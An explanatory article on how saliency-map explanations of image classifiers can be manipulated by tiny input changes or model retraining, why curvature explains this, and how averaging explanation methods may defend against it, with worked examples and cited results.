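# Defending heatmap explanations against manipulation by averaging, smoothing and regularisation, and when the defences fail

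## Heatmap explanations and how they can be manipulated

A heatmap explanation, often called a saliency map, marks the parts of an input, usually an image, that a neural network relied on for one prediction. Each pixel gets an importance score, and the scores are drawn in colour so that a viewer can lay them over the image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) places saliency maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers.

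A change to an image that no viewer would notice can substantially alter the heatmap without changing the prediction. Researchers have proposed several fairly simple defences, such as averaging the heatmaps of different methods, smoothing a single method, or adding a penalty during training that favours networks whose heatmaps change less. Another is adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed to make it err. Whether any of these defences works depends a good deal on what the attacker knows and can change.

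People want heatmaps because a classifier's output is only a label and a probability. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, users want to know which features mattered and by how much. An explanation method assigns each feature a number. These explanations can inform important decisions. A doctor might use the heatmap of a pathology image to choose a biopsy site, an example from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. An auditor might want evidence that a model ignored discriminating attributes, a use considered by Rieger and Hansen (2020) in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*.

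Different explanation methods can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, even without an attacker. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods rest on different assumptions, so it helps to know what each one computes.

### The explanation methods

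Here $x$ is the image, $g(x)$ is the network's score for the class it predicts, and $h(x)$ is the heatmap. All the definitions below except that of Grad-CAM follow *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019).

The gradient method produces a gradient map by taking the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, $h(x) = \partial g / \partial x$. A high value means a tiny change in that pixel would change the score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. For a linear model, each product is the pixel's exact contribution to the score.

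Both can miss a pixel whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score rises one for one with a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the derivative is 0, although the pixel has raised the score by 1. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image $u$, for instance a black one, to the actual image, and multiplying by the distance travelled:

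$$h_i(x) = (x_i - u_i) \int_0^1 g'_i\big(u + s\,(x - u)\big)\, ds$$

Here $i$ numbers the pixels, $g'_i$ is the derivative of the score with respect to pixel $i$, and $s$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the missing 1.

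Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by setting negative components to zero each time the derivative passes back through a non-linearity, which removes much of the visual noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a relevance of 1 at the predicted class and works backwards through the layers. In the version Dombrowski and colleagues use, each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions (activation times positive weight), with a special rule for the layer next to the pixels. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they get 0.6 and 0.2.

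Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer, where the network holds a small grid of positions with many channels at each. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, write its core as a weighted sum over channels,

$$\Phi_i^c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_i^k$$

where $A_i^k$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $i$, and the weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the derivative of the score for class $c$ with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives a coarse map. The methods therefore differ visibly in texture: Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe Grad-CAM as much coarser than LRP, and gradient maps as noisier than LRP.

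### What counts as a manipulation, and who gains

Dombrowski and colleagues set three conditions for a targeted input manipulation. Given an image $x$ and a target heatmap $h^t$ that the attacker has chosen, the altered image $x'$ must satisfy all of them:

1. The network's output stays nearly the same, $g(x') \approx g(x)$. Here $g$ stands for the probabilities of all the classes, so it is not enough that the winning label survives.
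2. The heatmap lands close to the target, $h(x') \approx h^t$.
3. The change to the image, $\|x' - x\|$, is too small for a viewer to notice.

The target can be anything. In the opening illustration of their paper it is a line of text announcing that the explanation was manipulated.

An untargeted manipulation has no chosen target and only needs to make the heatmap differ from the original. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) defines an ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, as a perturbation that humans do not notice and that changes the predicted class. Model manipulation alters the network instead of the image. The table follows the distinctions in Baniecki and Biecek's (2023) survey of attacks on explanations, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

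| Attack | What the attacker changes | Prediction | Heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted input manipulation | the image, slightly | nearly the same | close to a chosen target |
| Untargeted input manipulation | the image, slightly | the same label | different from the original |
| Ordinary adversarial example | the image, slightly | a different label | no requirement |
| Model manipulation | the network's weights | nearly the same on all images | different on all images |

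An attacker can use a targeted manipulation to attach a particular false explanation to a correct decision. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a model that rightly refuses a loan but shows the wrong reason, so the applicant cannot fix the actual problem. They also point out that a false explanation can hide a model's bias, or discredit the model by attributing a fair refusal to race or religion. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes a chest X-ray that a system correctly labels as pneumonia while the heatmap points away from the affected part of the lung. The radiologist may then doubt the correct diagnosis, and monitoring that checks only the predictions would not catch the misleading heatmap.

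An untargeted manipulation would serve a saboteur who only needs the heatmap to be useless. Someone who gains from an ordinary adversarial example wants the model to make a wrong decision, such as misreading a traffic sign, and may not care whether anyone looks at a heatmap.

Model manipulation is a tool for whoever owns the model. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who finds that his income-prediction model relies on race and, instead of fixing it, retrains it so that the explanation no longer shows this to the regulator. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy fell by only about 2% for the network's first guess and 1% for its top five. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trained networks whose class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) misleadingly highlight the edges of the image.

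### What the attacker knows and may do

In the input manipulations of Ghorbani, Dombrowski, Rieger and their co-workers, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and has full control over the image, but cannot change the network. Researchers call this a white-box attack. It assumes the attacker has a lot of access, but this is plausible because anyone can download the standard image classifiers. Babadi and Karimipour call their attacker "grey-box", but that attacker can still run the model and obtain its gradients, so it is closer to a white-box attacker than the name suggests.

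An attacker who knows the network may still not know the defence. Rieger and Hansen distinguish two cases. In the first, the attacker doesn't know which explanation method the defender will use and has to target a different one. In the second, the attacker knows exactly which methods are averaged, and in what proportions, and targets the average itself. An attack like the second, made with full knowledge of the defence and aimed at the defended heatmap, is called an adaptive attack. A defence hasn't really been tested if it has only faced attacks on undefended heatmaps. The result also depends on the attack budget, which is the size of change and the amount of optimisation that the test allows. A heatmap that withstands a short attack may fail under a longer one.

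This threat model does not entirely fit one of the usual motives. Rieger and Hansen open with "fairwashing", in which a company hides discriminatory practices behind innocent-looking explanations, but they then assume an attacker who cannot change the weights. A company that trained the model can change them, and would find that easier than altering every image an auditor might try. Input manipulation better fits outsiders who submit or handle the images but do not control the network.

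### Measuring how close two heatmaps are

Pearson correlation compares the patterns of two heatmaps and ignores their overall brightness and contrast. For heatmaps $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical patterns. Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ most important pixels that two heatmaps have in common. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, so 0 means identical. Structural similarity compares small windows of two pictures for average brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives 1 for identical pictures.

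Take a heatmap of five pixels, with scores that sum to one:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original heatmap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Target heatmap | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Heatmap after manipulation | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every row has a mean of 0.20. After subtracting it, the manipulated heatmap is −0.05, 0.20, −0.10, −0.10, 0.05 and the target is −0.10, 0.20, −0.10, −0.10, 0.10. The products of the matching entries sum to 0.07. The squared entries sum to 0.065 for the manipulated heatmap and 0.08 for the target, and the square root of the product of these sums is about 0.072. The correlation is therefore 0.07 / 0.072, or about 0.97. Pixels 2 and 5 are the two most important in both heatmaps, so the top-2 intersection is 100%.

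The attack accounts for only part of this apparently complete success. Pixel 2 is bright in both the original and the target, so they already had a correlation of 0.50 and a top-2 intersection of 50% before the attack.

The same thing happens with real heatmaps. Rieger and Hansen note that the heatmaps of two randomly chosen images have a base similarity that depends on the method's structure. A method that tends to produce smooth blobs near the middle of the picture will make unrelated images look alike, while one that produces fine speckle will not. Suppose the attack raises a second method's correlation from 0.05 to 0.75 on the same pair of images. That is a change of 0.70, against 0.47 for the first method, yet the second method would seem more robust because its raw score is lower than the 0.97 above.

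Rieger and Hansen therefore report the difference

$$m(h^t, h(x')) - m(h^t, h(x))$$

for each measure $m$, which is how much closer to the target the attack brought the heatmap. Zero means that it achieved nothing. For mean squared error a successful attack gives a negative number, since the distance shrinks. The correction is not perfect. A method with a base correlation of 0.5 can never gain more than 0.5, so heatmaps that all look alike will score well partly because there is little left to gain.

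The measures also differ in how well they match what a person sees. Rieger and Hansen found informally that mean squared error tracks visible changes poorly, probably because a few extreme pixels dominate it.

### The first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues published the earlier result, which was mostly untargeted. They used 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labelled correctly. They tested the gradient method, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures relevance against a reference image. They limited how far any single pixel could change and required the predicted label to stay the same. To compare the original and manipulated heatmaps, they counted how many of the top 1,000 pixels the two shared and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's formula applied to the pixels' ranks.

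In the paper's baseline, randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 units (presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale) was enough to bring the average overlap of the top 1,000 pixels below 30% for all three methods. These random changes did not much alter the overall shape of the heatmaps, though, and deliberate changes of the same size did far more damage on both measures. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate. The paper also has a targeted variant, which shifts importance into a chosen region. In one example, the network still classifies the image as a trailer truck, but the heatmap highlights a cloud above it. Because each image needs its own target region, the paper gives only example pictures for this variant, not averages.

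Dombrowski and colleagues tested the targeted version systematically. Their main network was VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer classifier already trained on ImageNet, and they ran 100 images for each of six methods: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a form of backpropagation that multiplies the weights by learned patterns. For each run they drew two images at random, took the heatmap of one as the target, and altered the other to produce it. A picture of a dog, for example, ended up with the heatmap of a cat.

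The attack worked on all six methods, producing heatmaps that were close to their targets by correlation, structural similarity and mean squared error. The altered images stayed very similar to the originals, no classification changed, and the median change in the network's output vector was of the order of 0.001. The group got comparable results on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and also succeeded on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The similarity scores are raw, so they do not show which of the six methods is the most fragile. The group did not test Grad-CAM. Rieger and Hansen later left it out of their attacks too, because they concentrated on methods already shown to be vulnerable.

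Newer models still have this problem. *eXIAA* (2025) reports changing ImageNet heatmaps while prediction confidence moved by less than 5% on average, except at the strongest settings. Babadi and Karimipour tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using heatmaps that show how well each patch of the image fits a phrase. Probabilities moved by at most 0.004. The overlap of the top patches, measured as intersection over union, was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, so roughly 62% to 71% of them stayed in place. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, it was 0.73 to 0.87. The shift is real on ImageNet and rather modest on Flickr30k, but neither is the near-total replacement that Dombrowski's group achieved on VGG-16.

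Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the explanation methods are not simply broken, because a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at a particular image both before and after the manipulation. The two maps differ because the network's gradient points in a different direction at the altered image, even though the two images look the same to a person.

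## Why a small change can redraw a heatmap

In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation of why the gradient can turn so far between two such images. All the images that get exactly the same score for the predicted class form a surface in the space of possible images, much as the points at one height form a contour line on a map. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, so the surface has 150,527 dimensions. An attacker can therefore move an image along the surface in a great many directions without changing the score.

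The score does not change along this surface, so its slope in every direction along it is zero, and the gradient is always perpendicular to the surface. Similarly, the steepest way uphill on a map is at right angles to the contour line. A walker who follows a straight contour always has the steepest ascent on the same compass bearing, but where a contour rounds a sharp spur, the bearing changes within a few steps. The gradient map corresponds to that bearing, with one number per pixel. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it will change the gradient's direction and redraw the heatmap.

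The curvature of a line at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the line there. Moving 0.02 along a circle of radius 0.02 turns the perpendicular by 57 degrees, while the same step along a circle of radius 2 turns it by about half a degree.

### A network with two units

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, which can stand for an image of two pixels, and two units:

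$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w_1 \cdot x) + \mathrm{relu}(w_2 \cdot x), \qquad w_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \quad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

The function relu(z), short for rectified linear unit, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit with a positive input is on and adds its weight vector to the gradient. A unit that is off adds nothing. Here are two points on either side of the line where the unit with weights $w_1$ switches on:

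| | Point A | Point B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel values | (0.49, −0.51) | (0.50, −0.49) |
| $w_1 \cdot x$ | −0.014 (off) | 0.007 (on) |
| $w_2 \cdot x$ | 0.707 (on) | 0.700 (on) |
| Output | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Gradient | (0.71, −0.71) | (1.41, 0) |

The points are only 0.022 apart and have the same output, because the $w_1$ unit gains at B exactly what the $w_2$ unit loses. But the gradient turns by 45 degrees between them, so only one of the two pixels matters at B, although both matter equally at A.

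The contour through A and B is made of straight segments. It runs diagonally to a corner at (0.5, −0.5), then vertically to another at (0.5, 0.5), where the $w_2$ unit switches off and the gradient turns by another 45 degrees. The gradient is constant along each segment and changes direction only at the corners.

### From curvature to a bound

For a smooth network, one can put a limit on how much the gradient changes. The tool is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $j$ changes as pixel $i$ changes. The argument in the 2020 paper goes like this, with $h$ for the gradient map:

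1. Choose any path $\gamma(t)$ from the original image $x$ to the altered image $x'$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. A tiny step $\dot\gamma\,dt$ along it changes the gradient by $H\dot\gamma\,dt$.
2. Adding up the steps gives the whole change:

$$h(x') - h(x) = \int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt$$

3. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and a matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its norm. So the change is no longer than $\int_0^1 \|H(\gamma(t))\|\,\|\dot\gamma(t)\|\,dt$.
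4. Replace the norm by the largest value $H^*$ that it takes. What remains of the integral is the length of the path, $L(\gamma)$:

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le H^* L(\gamma)$$

The shortest path is a straight line, so the change in the gradient is at most $H^*$ times the size of the change to the image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives the same bound in this form. Dombrowski's group measure the Hessian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, use the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so its bound is at least as tight.

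The inequality also implies that a large change in the gradient map over a short distance requires strong curvature nearby. Between A and B, the gradient changes by a vector of length 1 over a distance of 0.022. Any smooth network with those gradients at A and B must therefore have a Hessian norm of at least 1/0.022, or about 45, somewhere on the line between the two points.

The 2019 theorem works with the surface of constant output itself. It compares gradients scaled to length one, $n = \nabla g / \|\nabla g\|$, since scaling does not alter the relative importance of the pixels. At each point the surface has a set of principal curvatures, the rates at which $n$ turns along a set of mutually perpendicular directions in the surface. Write $\lambda_{max}$ for the one with the largest absolute value anywhere in the neighbourhood, and $d_g(p, p_0)$ for the geodesic distance, the length of the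 shortest route from $p$ to $p_0$ that stays on the surface. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus activation, a smooth stand-in for relu. The proof first bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant computed from the weights. It then divides by the length of the gradient to bound the principal curvatures, and integrates along the route to get the theorem. The theorem has to assume that the gradient's length is at least some positive $c$ everywhere, because the proof divides by that length and a small change to a very short gradient can greatly alter its direction.

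Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the geodesic distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look alike may be far apart along the surface. The 2020 bound doesn't require the path to stay on the surface, which suits real attacks better because they keep the output only approximately constant.

### Counting kinks in ReLU networks

Most of the networks in the early attacks use ReLU, so their Hessian is zero wherever it exists. It is zero at both A and B, although the gradients there differ by 45 degrees. The gradient changes only at the kink between them, where the Hessian is undefined.

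Dombrowski and colleagues get round this in 2020 by treating the second derivative of relu as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of one. The bound only uses the Hessian inside an integral, and the integral across such a spike is finite. In the example, crossing the kink adds $w_1$ to the gradient, which is the correct jump. For a fully connected network with weight matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$, and a path along which the output is constant, their theorem is

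$$\|h(x) - h(x')\|^2 \le \sum_{\text{kinks}} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|_F^2$$

The sum has one term for each kink that the path crosses. In the two-unit network, the squared Frobenius norm is 2 for the layer that holds $w_1$ and $w_2$, and 2 for the output layer, whose weights are both 1. The bound therefore allows a squared change of 4 per kink, while the actual squared change between A and B is 1.

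This bound improves on a trivial one only when the path between two images crosses fewer than four kinks. Write $P$ for the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Each ReLU activation has a slope of at most 1, so the network's gradient is never longer than $P$, and any two gradients differ by at most $2P$. With $n$ kinks, the theorem bounds the difference by $\sqrt{n}\,P$, which reaches $2P$ at four kinks. In a large network, a path between two images will presumably cross far more than four.

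$P$ is also enormous in practice. Dombrowski's group report a weight norm of about 31 for a six-layer network trained without any of their defences. If every layer had that norm, $P$ would be in the hundreds of millions. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this network, which is mostly convolutional. The bound gives a reason to aim for smaller weights, but it can't certify any particular heatmap.

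Measured curvatures of ReLU networks need care too, because they depend on the step length used. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), which studies the boundaries between a classifier's classes, notes that researchers compute such curvatures from finite differences, in effect on a smoothed version of the boundary. For example, the jump between A and B gives a rate of 45 over a distance of 0.022, and would give 90 over half that distance.

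### High curvature does not guarantee a successful attack

These are all upper bounds, so low curvature everywhere within the attacker's reach guarantees a stable gradient map. The map can also be stable without this condition, and examples are easy to find.

The function $g(x) = 50x_1^2$ on two pixels has a Hessian norm of 100, more than twice the 45 computed above. But its gradient is $(100x_1, 0)$, so wherever the gradient is nonzero, the heatmap puts all the importance on pixel 1, and no attack can change that. The contours are straight lines, and the score gets steeper across them, which makes the Hessian large without changing the gradient's direction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) describes the Hessian and the 2019 account as equivalent up to normalisation. That is slightly too strong, because the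 paper measures the curvature of the function's graph, which is large in this example even though the surfaces of constant output are flat.

The ranking of the pixels may stay the same even when the gradient changes. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) shows that the order of pixels $i$ and $j$ depends on the difference between rows $i$ and $j$ of the Hessian. If the rows are identical, however large their entries, a step adds the same amount to both scores and the gap between them stays the same.

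The bend must also be close enough for an attacker to reach. The point (−1, −2) lies on the same contour as A but is 2.1 away from the nearest corner, so a change of 0.022 does not alter its gradient, even though the contour's curvature at the corner is infinite.

Targeted manipulation, which reproduces the heatmap of an arbitrary other image, also requires the gradient to be able to turn in many directions. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$. If the Hessian $H$ stretched only one direction strongly, an attacker could do little more than push the heatmap towards or away from a single pattern. The success of the targeted attacks on VGG-16 therefore suggests that its surface bends in a great many directions, which a single number such as $\lambda_{max}$ does not capture.

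The Hessian norm also depends on scale. Multiply a network's score by ten and the Hessian norm grows tenfold, but so does the gradient, and the heatmap's pattern stays the same. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the Hessian norm by the length of the gradient and call the result normalised curvature. They prove that if it never exceeds $\delta_C$, then a change $\epsilon$ to the image satisfies

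$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x + \epsilon) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le \|\epsilon\|\,\delta_C\, e^{\|\epsilon\|\,\delta_C}$$

where $f$ is the network's loss. For small steps the right-hand side is roughly the step length times the normalised curvature.

Two measures of curvature can rank the same networks in opposite orders. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Srinivas and colleagues trained one network with a penalty on the length of the gradient and another with layers designed for low curvature. The network with the gradient penalty had the lower Hessian norm (777 against 1,144) but the higher normalised curvature (89 against 70).

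Their standard network had an average normalised curvature of 271. By the approximation for small steps, an input change of length 0.004 could alter the gradient by as much as the gradient's own length. They tested the prediction with random noise of lengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The measured changes followed the predicted trend closely, and the gradients of the networks with the lowest curvature were about ten times as stable as those of standard networks. This is good evidence that curvature matters, but random noise rarely points in the worst direction, which is the one an attacker looks for.

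### Heatmaps other than the gradient map

The published proofs cover only gradient maps, but the argument extends to some other methods that are close to the gradient. For example, in gradient times input, a limit on how much the derivatives change also limits how much their products with the input change.

The result is slightly better for integrated gradients. When the image moves by $\delta$, a point a fraction $s$ of the way from the baseline moves by only $s\delta$. The gradient averaged over the path can therefore change by at most half of $H^*\|\delta\|$, if $H^*$ holds along the whole path. This fits the finding by Ghorbani's group that integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate of the three methods they tested.

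Guided backpropagation and LRP are different, because their heatmaps are not derivatives of the score and the Hessian does not directly control them. Dombrowski's group said in 2019 that their experiments strongly suggested a similar theory for propagation-based methods, and left it to future work. In 2020 they added random noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, and correlated the heatmaps before and after. They compared an ordinary network with one that they had trained for low curvature:

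| Method | Ordinary network | Low-curvature network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every method improved, including the two the theory doesn't cover. But these results are again for random noise, and LRP had little room to improve. Its 0.91 is not evidence that LRP resists attack, since the same group successfully manipulated LRP and five other methods in 2019.

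Mehrpanah and colleagues scaled each heatmap to length one and measured how far an attack could move it, with a deduction for any change in the network's output. A score of 0 means no movement and 2 means a complete reversal. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the average score was 0.61 for the gradient map, 0.22 for Grad-CAM, 0.12 for gradient times input, 0.10 for integrated gradients and 0.03 for guided backpropagation. These averages all come from the same kind of network, so how easily a heatmap moves depends on the explanation method as well as the network's curvature. For maps built from a transformer's attention weights, the same group argue that curvature does not govern stability at all.

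## Averaging several explanation methods

Explanation methods compute different things from the same network, and some are harder to manipulate than others. A defender can therefore average the heatmaps from several methods instead of relying on one. Rieger and Hansen proposed this defence in 2020 under the name AGG-Mean. It does not change the network and adds little computing time.

AGG-Mean takes two steps. It divides each heatmap by the sum of its own scores, so that every heatmap sums to one and no method dominates merely because its numbers are large. Then it averages the results pixel by pixel:

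$$\bar{E} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} E_j$$

Here $J$ is the number of methods and $E_j$ is the normalised heatmap of method $j$. Suppose one method gives three pixels the scores 2, 1 and 1, and another gives them 10, 30 and 10. Normalising turns these into (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), and the average is (0.35, 0.425, 0.225). The methods have equal weights because they are assumed to be equally good.

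Dividing by the sum inflates the scores when positive and negative ones nearly cancel. Scores of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so normalising would turn them into 30 and −29. A longer version of the work, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), keeps only the positive scores in its ImageNet tests of heatmap quality. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness measure for explanations, normalises with absolute values instead.

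The longer version also defines AGG-Var, which gives less importance to pixels on which the methods disagree:

$$E_{\text{Var}} = \frac{\bar{E}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

At each pixel, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. Rieger and Hansen set $\epsilon$ to ten times the average $\sigma$, which keeps the penalty for disagreement fairly small. A pixel with average disagreement loses 9% of its score compared with one where all the methods agree, and a pixel with five times the average disagreement loses a third.

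They did not test AGG-Var against attacks. The heatmaps appear in both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the attacker's optimisation awkward but, as they point out, also makes the defence much harder to evaluate. A heatmap that resists one optimiser might still fail against another.

### Why an average tends to have less error

Rieger and Hansen's theoretical argument comes from ensemble learning, where averaging the predictions of several models usually reduces the error. They suppose that each image has a true heatmap $\hat{E}$ and define a method's error as its squared distance from that. Then for any image

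$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \hat{E}\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - \hat{E}\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2$$

In words, the average error of the methods equals the error of their mean plus their spread around the mean. Expanding the square of $E_j - \hat{E} = (E_j - \bar{E}) + (\bar{E} - \hat{E})$ gives the two squared terms on the right and a cross term, $2(E_j - \bar{E})\cdot(\bar{E} - \hat{E})$. The cross terms sum to zero over the methods because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

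The spread can't be negative, so the mean is at least as accurate as the methods are on average. Take a single pixel with a true value of 0, for which three methods give 0, 1 and 5:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Squared distance from the true value | 0 | 1 | 25 | 8.67 |
| Squared distance from the mean | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4.67 |

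The mean estimate of 2 has an error of 4, and 4 + 4.67 = 8.67. Averaging has more than halved the typical error. But method 1 was exactly right, and using it alone would have been better, so the argument supports averaging only for someone who can't tell which method is best.

The gain also depends on the methods making different mistakes. If the three estimates were 4, 5 and 6, their average error would be 25.67, and the error of their mean would still be 25. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and LRP all work backwards through the same network, so they might well share some mistakes.

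In the longer paper's tests, the average did better than the theory guarantees. The test replaced segments of an image with an uninformative baseline, starting with those the heatmap marked as most important, and measured how quickly the network's score fell. A faster fall means the heatmap identified the parts that mattered. On five ImageNet networks, an average of five methods matched or beat each of the five alone. The average scored 81.1 against 77.8 for the best single method on ResNet-101, 86.6 against 86.1 on VGG-19, and tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9 on ResNet-50. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the average was not clearly better than the best single method.

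The case for AGG-Mean as a defence needs a separate argument, because the decomposition measures how far a heatmap lies from a supposed true map, while an attack succeeds by changing the heatmap. An average that is accurate on ordinary images might still change a lot when someone deliberately alters the image. It is also possible for a heatmap to be stable but uninformative, since a method that returned the same picture for every image would never change and would be useless as an explanation.

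### Why an average might be harder to move

Rieger and Hansen's hypothesis is that an attack exploits places where one method's heatmap changes unusually fast, and that the same altered image does much less to other methods. If so, averaging dilutes the attack. Suppose an attack on one of three methods moves its heatmap all the way to the target and moves each of the others 20% of the way. The average then moves

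$$\frac{1 + 0.2 + 0.2}{3} \approx 0.47$$

or a little under half the way. With $J$ methods and a fraction $t$ of the attack transferring to each of the others, the average moves $(1 + (J-1)t)/J$ of the way. Ten methods with 20% transfer would reduce the movement to 28%, but no number of methods can push it below 20%.

The calculation assumes that every method influences the average equally. Normalisation doesn't ensure this, because a method with sharply peaked heatmaps can still determine which pixel ranks highest. Suppose one method gives four pixels the scores (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and another gives them (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40). Pixel 1 is then the most important in the average, with 0.535. An attacker who moves only the first method's peak to pixel 2 makes pixel 2 the most important, with 0.585, although the second heatmap hasn't changed.

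The dilution argument also applies only to an attacker who targets one method. An adaptive attacker can target the average itself, because AGG-Mean, like each individual method, is a function of the image that an optimiser can work on.

The identity from the error argument turns out to be useful here if one applies it to changes instead of errors. Write $d_j$ for the change in method $j$'s heatmap between the original and the altered image, and $\bar{d}$ for the change in the average. Then

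$$\|\bar{d}\|^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|d_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|d_j - \bar{d}\|^2$$

The squared movement of the average heatmap is never larger than the average squared movement of the individual methods' heatmaps, and it is smaller whenever those heatmaps move differently. This holds for every altered image, including the best one an adaptive attacker can find.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove a similar bound for ordinary distances. They define a method's average sensitivity as the average distance between its explanation of one input and its explanations of nearby inputs with the same prediction. For two methods with weights $w$ and $1 - w$, the combination's sensitivity $\mu$ satisfies

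$$\mu(\text{combination}) \le w\,\mu(\text{method 1}) + (1 - w)\,\mu(\text{method 2})$$

They then conclude that a combination is no more sensitive than even its most stable member, which does not follow. If one method's heatmap never changes and the other's changes by 1, their equally weighted average changes by 0.5, so it is more stable than the second method but less stable than the first. A defender who averages a stable method with several fragile ones may therefore get a less stable heatmap than the stable method alone would give.

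A small example shows how limited transfer also hampers an attacker who aims at the average. Suppose there are three methods, and each responds only to changes of the image in its own direction, at right angles to the other two. A step of length 1 in the right direction moves that method's heatmap all the way to the target and leaves the others alone. The attacker has several options:

| What the attacker does | Length of the step | How far the average moves |
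| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks one method | 1 | 33% |
| Attacks the average, splitting the step equally | 1 | 58% |
| Attacks the average with a longer step | 1.73 | 100% |

In the second row, the step has a component of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, in each direction, so each heatmap moves 58% of the way. An attacker who knows about the defence is nearly twice as successful, but still falls short of the 100% that the same step would achieve against a single undefended method. A step 1.73 times as long defeats the defence entirely, even though an attack on one method has no effect on the others. In this example, averaging therefore increases the size of the change the attacker needs by a factor of at most the square root of the number of methods.

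Real methods are unlikely to be that independent, because an altered image that switches one of the network's units on or off can change the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP maps at once.

### Rieger and Hansen's attack experiments

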